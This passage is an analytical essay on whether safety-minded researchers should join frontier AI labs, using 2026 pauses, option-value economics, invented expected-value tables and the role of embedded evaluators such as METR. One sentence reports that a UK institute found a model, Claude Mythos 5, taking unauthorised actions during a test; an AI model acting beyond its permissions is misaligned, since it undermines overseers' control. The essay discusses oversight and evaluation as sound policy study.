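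Lifland's figure leaves out the main thing Anthropic says it wants from the delay. If six weeks of security work prevents a theft of the weights, it could be worth much more than three days' delay to dangerous AI, so the delay should be judged mostly by what the transferred staff achieve. The model can still show that someone who joins a lab to slow AI down may win a dramatic decision about pretraining and gain almost no time, when a rule about which models researchers may use for their work could gain more.

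Lifland and Amodei also disagree about how much time the world needs. Lifland thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. Amodei suggests that good choices can make the risks "very small", and his second essay puts much less emphasis on an agreement with China.

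In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the strategy behind the steps. Amodei calls it a "Race to the Top": a leading company shows that responsible practices are possible, and competitors copy them. Mowshowitz replies that a company at the frontier also draws its competitors into a race to superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for that. He adds that a company could set an example from second place. Days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, went further, declaring that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

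Amodei first answers that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He still rejects a complete stop, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead. He also says that job candidates have made the Race to the Top work. When candidates accept an offer from Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. Mowshowitz likes this effect but worries that candidates may exaggerate such reasons to seem a good fit.

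Dearnaley illustrated the case for continuing with hypothetical numbers. Suppose a fast race has an 80 per cent chance of ending well if Anthropic leads it and a 60 per cent chance if someone else does. If Anthropic alone stopped, the chance of a good outcome would fall by 20 percentage points. But this assumes that Anthropic will finish first if it continues, and that its presence in the race does not affect how carefully the others behave.

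Suppose instead that Anthropic has a one in three chance of finishing first, and let x be the chance of a good outcome if a rival does. If Anthropic continues, the overall chance of a good outcome is (1/3 × 0.8) + (2/3 × x). When x is 50 per cent, this equals the 60 per cent chance if Anthropic stops. Continuing is therefore better unless competition from Anthropic lowers x from 60 per cent to below 50. Amodei believes his company makes rivals safer, which would raise x above 60. Mowshowitz fears that the race undoes much of that benefit. The numbers are invented and nobody has measured x, but a prospective employee needs some view of it before joining a lab to improve its decisions.

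### Which parts of the argument the year tested

The plan to join early matters most when leaders want to go ahead and staff stop them. None of the documented pauses clearly fits that description. Altman said a breach had forced OpenAI to stop, and Amodei had been arguing for a slower pace for months before he announced the delay to pretraining. Staff influence is hard to detect when a leader already agrees with them. The debates that Mills reported come closest to a real conflict, but those who wanted to end all training of new models had not won by the end of November.

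Events in 2026 provided some evidence about when safety staff should speak up. OpenAI announced one pause and began another within about five weeks, and by the end of November Anthropic had made separate decisions about pretraining, internal use, release and research. Nobody could have known in July which of these decisions would matter most. An employee who kept quiet all summer to preserve goodwill would have missed the weeks when the companies were redesigning their monitoring. Staff who spoke up early and often had more chances to be useful, although they risked being ignored later.

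Outsiders learned of several decisions late. Anthropic, for example, disclosed its summer pauses only after most of the training had resumed. But outsiders had more power than people who argue for joining assume. The UK's AI Security Institute itself reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during one of its tests, and OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face breach. Those investigators gained access within weeks because they already had relevant expertise and a reputation for independence. They did not need years on the company's staff to get it, though they had no power to stop a training run.

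Anthropic's transfers weaken the claim that nobody can get into position at short notice. Once its leaders wanted more safety and security work, they could reassign over 100 people who already understood the company's systems. One concerned employee who had waited years in a junior security job would have added little to that number. But somebody has to decide what the newcomers should work on and check whether it helps, so experienced safety staff may have become more valuable for a while. The transfers also add skill rather than conviction about safety, and an engineer whom a manager reassigned may not object when the same manager wants to resume training.

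Length of service seems to matter most at the very top, among founders such as Amodei, Kaplan and Clark, which doesn't help someone applying for a job now. Coxon drew public attention by leaving, and on the day of the listing spoke to more than 100 protesters outside the company's San Francisco headquarters. There is no sign that this changed the company's plans, but also no proof that staying would have done more.

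In January, Anthropic has to decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin pretraining. By then its rivals may have released stronger models, and the delay will have used up six weeks of any lead it had. If the security staff ask for more time and Amodei agrees although he wanted to start, they will have changed his decision, which is what safety staff join labs to do. The public will learn of this only if someone involved discloses it.

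## Weighing the chance of late influence against present costs

If Anthropic's security staff do win more time in January, some of them will have already spent years at the company, where they may have helped build stronger models, kept quiet about things that worried them and turned down useful work elsewhere. Someone who takes a job to influence late decisions faces these drawbacks every month, while the benefit comes at the end, if at all. Defenders of the plan can answer that the job has option value, a term with a precise meaning in economics.

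### Option value in economics

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the standard theory in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Under the usual rule, a company should invest whenever the expected income is greater than the cost. Dixit and Pindyck showed that this rule is wrong when the company can't get its money back, faces an uncertain future and could invest later instead. By investing now, the company gives up a valuable chance to decide later with better information.

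Their simplest example is a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, a company that builds now can expect a profit, in today's money, of

−1,600 + (200 + 200/1.1 + 200/1.1² + …) = −1,600 + 2,200 = $600

A company that waits a year will build only if the price has gone up, so its expected profit is

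0.5 × [−1,600/1.1 + (300/1.1 + 300/1.1² + …)] = 0.5 × (−1,455 + 3,000) ≈ $773

Waiting loses a year's income but is still worth $173 more, because the company never builds a factory that turns out to be a mistake.

Companies also pay to keep a choice open. An oil company that leases a field buys the right to drill later, and if the oil price falls, it can leave the oil in the ground and lose only the cost of the lease. Similarly, a concerned insider accepts the downsides of the job now, hoping to be able to act once they know which system is dangerous and what the leaders intend.

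The same theory gives an outsider a reason not to join yet. Someone who joins a lab can later quit, but can't take back the help they gave or the confidentiality agreement they signed. An outsider can wait to see which company leads and how it behaves, for as long as the labs keep hiring.

### Where the comparison fails

An oil company knows when its lease runs out, but an employee can lose the chance to influence a decision without anyone telling them. A manager may leave them off an access list, or the one executive who listened to them may change jobs. They could then stay for another year, accepting the job's drawbacks for the sake of influence they no longer have.

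An employee can resign only once, and one who leaves over a training run in March can't object to a worse one in June. In Dixit and Pindyck's theory of choices that a company can make only once, more uncertainty about the future is generally a reason to wait longer. An insider who followed that advice could end up like the officials Hirschman described, who always found a reason to stay. But waiting is worth less if the insider may lose the position first. If the chance of losing it is 26 per cent each year, a decision one year away must matter about 1.35 times as much as today's (1 ÷ 0.74) to justify waiting. Quieter objections use up less goodwill, and may add to it if they prove right.

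The employee's goals and judgment may also change over time. An oil company wants profit throughout a lease, and the oil price doesn't depend on who checks it. An employee who decides after three years that the danger is smaller may have learned this from good research or absorbed the view from colleagues, and may not be able to tell which.

An oil company can't lose more than it paid for a lease, because it can choose not to drill. But an insider's option to influence their company can have negative value, because using that influence can do harm. For example, they might persuade a careful company to stop, and a careless rival might then take the lead.

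### A formula for one late decision

The value of being in place for one late decision is roughly a product of five terms:

value = q × s × r × d × L

- q is the chance that the decision arises at this company.
- s is the chance that the person is still there and trusted.
- r is the chance that the leaders are undecided.
- d is how much the person then shifts the chance of the safer choice.
- L is how much that choice lowers the risk of catastrophe.

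Each term assumes that the conditions before it hold. With invented figures, the result is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.000012

Together, the first three figures imply a 6 per cent chance that the person will face undecided leaders when the decision is made. In that case, the person raises the chance of the safer choice by two percentage points, and that choice lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. The expected reduction in risk is therefore 12 in a million. Over a three-year wait for the decision, the job would cancel out this benefit by adding four in a million to the risk each year.

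A low chance of success isn't a sufficient objection, because the best available option may succeed in only a minority of possible futures, as a commenter on *Ten people on the inside* pointed out. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, reducing its probability by 12 in a million saves 96,000 lives on average. But by the same calculation, raising its probability by four in a million each year causes an average of 32,000 deaths a year. The stakes multiply the benefit and the harm equally, so they don't change how the two compare.

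The next table changes one term at a time and keeps the others at their original values. Each break-even figure is the added risk per year, in millionths, that three years of waiting could justify. With the original values, the break-even figure is 4.

| Term | Low figure | Break-even | High figure | Break-even | Could anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 6 | Partly. Forecasters can estimate it and check later |
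| s | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 5.6 | Mostly, from staff records and interviews |
| r | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | Partly, if leaders record their views beforehand |
| d | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 20 | Hardly, because nobody sees what the leaders would otherwise have done |
| L | 0.0001 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 20 | No. It depends on models of an event that has not happened |

The easiest term to measure, s, changes the answer by a factor of seven, while the two hardest, d and L, change it by factors of 100 and 500. The value ranges from one in ten billion, with every term at its low figure, to about one in 630, with every term at its high figure. A confident answer in either direction therefore comes mostly from guesses about d and L.

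A company could learn something about d by having its leaders write down how likely they are to approve a release before each release meeting, and again after hearing from safety staff. Over several years, this would show how much safety staff usually sway the leaders, though perhaps not how much they would sway them in the most important decision.

Multiplying averages can also mislead when the terms depend on one another, and the people most able to change a decision may be the least likely to keep their jobs until it comes. Suppose half of all insiders are outspoken, with s = 0.2 and d = 0.035, and half are quiet, with s = 0.8 and d = 0.005. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.02, which multiply to 0.01. But the product is 0.007 for each outspoken insider and 0.004 for each quiet one, so the true average is 0.0055, a little over half as much.

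The term d should include only the difference between this person and whoever would hold the job instead. If the other candidate is equally concerned and persuasive, d is zero. But a company may face several late decisions, and an insider who could affect four of them equally would be worth about four times as much as one who could affect only one.

### What the job costs in the meantime

The harm that critics mention most is speeding up capabilities. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that bringing transformative AI forward by a year adds two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. An employee then breaks even if a year of their work brings transformative AI forward by an hour and three-quarters (0.000004 ÷ 0.02 = 0.0002 years). A researcher who does a thousandth of the research at a company responsible for a third of frontier progress brings it forward by nearly three hours,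 which is too much unless someone else would have done most of the same work. A safety researcher who contributes a tenth as much to capabilities brings it forward by about 17 minutes.

Employees can't rely on their leaders' good intentions to limit this cost. ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that Anthropic's pace doubled despite Amodei's calls to slow down.

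Safety research can also contribute to capabilities. Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn them into products, and that findings about dangerous abilities can inspire colleagues to build them. A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* saw an advantage in this overlap, because a company has its own reason to adopt a safeguard that improves its product, such as one that catches jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). The measures that a small safety team can most easily get a company to adopt may therefore also be the ones that help its business most.

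One reply to Ellen recommended even jobs in capabilities research, on the grounds that safety staff may not see all the company's work and that colleagues can more easily dismiss a worry from a safety specialist. Jacob Coxon's resignation from a pretraining job gives this some support. But in the example above, the capabilities researcher adds about 6.7 in a million to the risk each year, so d would have to rise from 0.02 to at least 0.033 to justify the job. Ellen also warns that a company can order safety staff to do work they never agreed to, and fire them if they refuse. Someone who joined in a safety role, which adds less risk, could therefore end up adding as much as a capabilities researcher.

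Staying silent to keep trust also means missing earlier chances to reduce risk. Suppose two smaller decisions come up each year, and speaking up about each would lower the risk by one in a million. An employee who says nothing for three years gives up a reduction of six in a million, half of what they hoped to gain from the late decision. Employees may also stay silent after they leave. Shlegeris has talked to many people who left labs because they thought the company was careless, and he wrote that most had not directly criticised it afterwards.

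Silence does more harm when many people choose it, because several hundred quiet employees can make politicians and the public think a company's staff are calm when they are worried. Some staff avoid this harm by speaking up while staying in their jobs. Hubinger and Marks, for example, have criticised Anthropic's plans and remained there. Someone considering a job at an AI company can find out whether its employees have disagreed with it in public and what happened to them next.

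The work a talented person gives up elsewhere may be a greater loss than either. If they could lower the risk by three in a million each year at a nonprofit, that alone would equal three-quarters of the break-even figure. The commenter who defended lab jobs against Ellen thought that paid safety research outside the labs was probably better still. But many people have no such offer, and for them the relevant comparison is with the work they can get.

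Safety staff also lend the company credibility, which helps it recruit idealistic researchers and reassure politicians and customers. The usual reply is that if they turned the job down, someone less able would take it and lend nearly as much credibility. Ellen answers that people can refuse as a community, and that if respected advisers such as 80,000 Hours stopped recommending these jobs, this would warn the public. In the same discussion, 80,000 Hours defended listing jobs at AI companies, including some outside safety, though it has since become more cautious about the non-safety jobs.

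### Safety work done while waiting

The good that an employee does in the meantime counts against these costs. If w is the reduction in risk from a year of their safety work, c the yearly cost and T the number of years until the decision, the whole sum is

net value = (q × s × r × d × L) + T × (w − c)

The table applies this to three invented jobs over three years, with all figures in millionths.

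| Job | Good done each year | Cost each year | Balance without late influence | Balance with late influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher with useful daily work | 6 | 2 | +12 | +24 |
| Safety job with little to do | 1 | 3 | −6 | +6 |
| Capabilities researcher | 0 | 7 | −21 | −9 |

The chance of late influence changes the verdict only for the safety job with little to do. In general, it changes a verdict only when a job's yearly costs exceed its yearly benefits by less than four in a million. People in that position are betting on d and L, the two terms nobody can measure well, whereas the alignment researcher can at least see whether the company uses their methods.

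### The wildlife agencies

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2025 that supporters of the plan overlook the downsides of keeping people in lab jobs. She objected to advice that people should take these jobs because she thought labs lead employees to adopt the company's outlook and bind them with confidentiality agreements. Shlegeris agreed that people somewhat overrate these jobs, but he thought that much of the best safety research took place inside the companies and that having safety-minded people there would be valuable when a company develops catastrophically dangerous AI.

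Elmore replied that this made sense but that having people in those positions was "not free". She had once considered a similar plan while working on wild animal welfare. Sympathetic people would take jobs at the US Fish and Wildlife Service or the Environmental Protection Agency and, when the time came, nudge the agency to help animals in ways that nobody else there cared about. She did some interviews, looked into historical cases and decided against it.

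Her main reason was that people would probably adopt the agency's values before they had a chance to make a difference. She added that even fairly senior people in a large organisation often have almost no discretion. She granted that labs are probably more flexible than agencies, but doubted that the principle was very different. She predicted that, "generously", one in ten safety researchers who joined a lab would still be working for the original purpose when it mattered. The others would no longer help the cause or would make the problem worse, and their friends outside would find it harder to oppose the company.

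Elmore did not name the historical cases or describe the interviews in the exchange, so readers can't judge how strongly they support her conclusion. One person replied that many people who had taken well-paid jobs to give money away seemed to have kept their values, certainly more than one in ten, but admitted having no data. The same person conceded that a lab's aims may conflict with a safety researcher's, whereas a finance firm's are merely unrelated to a donor's. Another suggestion was for employees to ask friends to watch for signs of change and step in. Elmore thought this underestimated the imbalance between a small community of nonprofits and some of the most valuable companies in the world. Elsewhere on the forum she has written that "influence from within" on AI does not work.

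Her estimate would cut the value by a factor of ten. If half of all recruits are still in place and trusted, but only one in ten of those still wants what they wanted at the start, s falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the value from 12 in a million to 1.2 in a million. The value would fall further if the other nine argued for going ahead. They would cancel out the tenth person's influence if each lowered the chance of the safer choice by only 0.22 percentage points (0.02 ÷ 9).

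The agencies are an imperfect comparison. An official has to follow statutes and formal procedures, whereas a chief executive can change a launch date during a video call, as Amodei did in 2025. That suggests d is higher at a lab. But lab employees usually have less protection against dismissal than civil servants, which suggests s is lower there.

### Why ten insiders are not worth ten times one

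Shlegeris wrote that ten concerned people are much better than none, but ten may be worth far less or far more than ten times the value of one. If each has a 50 per cent chance of still being in place, and one person is enough to deliver a warning, having ten instead of one raises the chance that somebody is there from 50 to 99.9 per cent, which only doubles it.

Now suppose that the leaders will listen only if at least five people object. A group of fewer than five then has no chance, while a group of ten has a 62 per cent chance of still including at least five. The eighth and ninth recruits add the most, about 14 percentage points each, and the twentieth adds less than half a point. A candidate therefore needs to know how many concerned people already work at the company and roughly how many it would take to change a decision.

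These figures assume that people lose their positions independently, but they often lose them together. OpenAI dissolved its whole Superalignment team, and dismissed three safety researchers at about the same time. In the next table, each of ten people still has a 50 per cent chance overall of staying. In the middle row, there is a 30 per cent chance that the company removes all ten, and if it does not, each has a 71 per cent chance of staying.

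| How people lose their positions | At least one remains | At least five remain | At least eight remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 99.9% | 62% | 5% |
| Partly together | 70% | 67% | 30% |
| All together or not at all | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Concerned staff whose plan needs only one of them to be present should work in different teams, under different managers, so that they are less likely to all be gone at once. If the plan needs most of the group, there is a stronger case for staying together, since they are more likely to all remain if their departures are linked.

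Colleagues also make it easier to speak up. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had given the same wrong answer. People went along with the group about a third of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, people conformed only about a quarter as often. Employees facing their managers have much more to lose than strangers judging lines, but the result suggests that a second objector can be worth more than the first. Concerned colleagues can also remind one another why they joined the company, but they can just as easily drift away from those reasons together, in which case nobody in the group will notice.

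### Joining late or working in government

Someone who builds a reputation elsewhere and joins late avoids most of the yearly costs. But they risk not being hired, because labs could quickly stop hiring once AI does most of the research.

A government official doesn't speed up a lab's research or own its shares. They may also deal with several companies, which makes a late decision more likely to fall within their work. Elmore's doubts about official discretion apply directly here, though she was considering people who would pursue an aim their agency did not share. Staff at an institute set up to test AI are openly employed to find dangers, so they don't have to wait for the right moment or hide what they want.

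The main weakness of such a post is its lack of power. In the United States, an official worried about a training run has to rely mostly on persuasion. If Congress passed something like the law Amodei has proposed, the officials applying it could have authority closer to Frances Kelsey's than any lab employee's is now.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

Another route is to become an outside evaluator. In September 2026, Amodei asked labs to admit such evaluators and give them access like an employee's, and in November he made them one of five principles for legislation. They would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that they can follow decisions about building and deploying a model and speak directly to employees.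 Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

Anthropic gave this kind of access to six people from METR in October. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish and can remove information only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

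Earlier terms were much weaker. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had to rely on the company's internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though it removed nothing.

An evaluator avoids several of the drawbacks of being an employee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent, meaning they should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it for money. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. METR's staff have no reason to save their criticism for later, since publishing it is their job. Three weeks after Anthropic announced employee-like access for outside evaluators, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks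 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disputed its confidence that they had not crossed an early-warning threshold.

Readers still have to take a lot on trust. Anthropic redacted evidence from the study of research speed, and METR could offer only descriptions in its place, including a table of what it could and could not discuss.

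Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take back. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works from a research centre where some lab staff also work. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably require METR to step aside. The essay appeared a month before the October terms, which address some of the worry about money and publication but not the worries about friendships or revocable access. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Amodei promised the access will be permanent, but without a law the company could still end it.

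The arrangement was also not widespread. OpenAI had announced no such plan by 19 October, according to IT之家, although Altman had praised the idea. Anthropic notes that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. But nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund them.

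An employee can do some things that an evaluator can't, such as repairing a weak safeguard, joining the meeting where leaders choose between two plans, or raising a concern an hour after noticing it. Evaluators have the most influence when there is time for publicity to have an effect. The two can also help each other. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. If managers tolerate this in practice, a worried employee can alert someone independent without going to the press, so staying silent in public does less harm. An evaluator new to the company's systems also needs employees who know where to look.

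### How short timelines change the sum

If the decision is close, the yearly costs add up over less time, but the insider also has less time to earn trust. The table takes s for each length of wait from the simple model of trust and turnover, using its middle rate of losing a position, and leaves the other four terms unchanged. The last column adds an invented one-off cost of five in a million, for example from abandoning a good research project halfway. All figures except s are in millionths.

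| Time from joining to the decision | s | Value of late influence | Break-even cost per year | Break-even with a one-off cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.21 | 4.9 | 20 | None |
| 6 months | 0.34 | 8.1 | 16 | 6.3 |
| 1 year | 0.47 | 11 | 11 | 6.2 |
| 3 years | 0.39 | 9.3 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 5 years | 0.22 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Short timelines make a job much easier to justify if its costs build up year by year. A person who joins one year before the decision can accept more than three times the yearly cost of someone who joins three years before. One-off costs reverse this when the wait is very short, because someone who joins three months before the decision has too little influence to justify what they gave up. Applying, moving and learning how the company works also take months, so someone without an offer has less time than the date of the decision suggests. One participant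 in the exchange about wildlife agencies thought that anyone recommending lab jobs on a three-year timeline should discuss how quickly a new employee can reach a senior engineering post.

The other terms would also change. If transformative AI is a year away, today's leading companies will probably still be in front, so q is higher for them. Their leaders might be more frightened and more willing to listen, or pressure from rivals might already have made up their minds. Any work that speeds up research could also do more harm in that year. Amodei believes that researchers can now learn a great deal about alignment from current models. If he is right, each week of study lost now matters more than one lost in 2023.

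Short timelines also reduce the value of some alternatives. A doctoral programme or a slow career in the civil service may not produce results in time, so there is less to lose by giving it up. An evaluator who already has access, or an official who is already drafting a law, remains almost as useful under short timelines and would have to start again as a newcomer at a lab.
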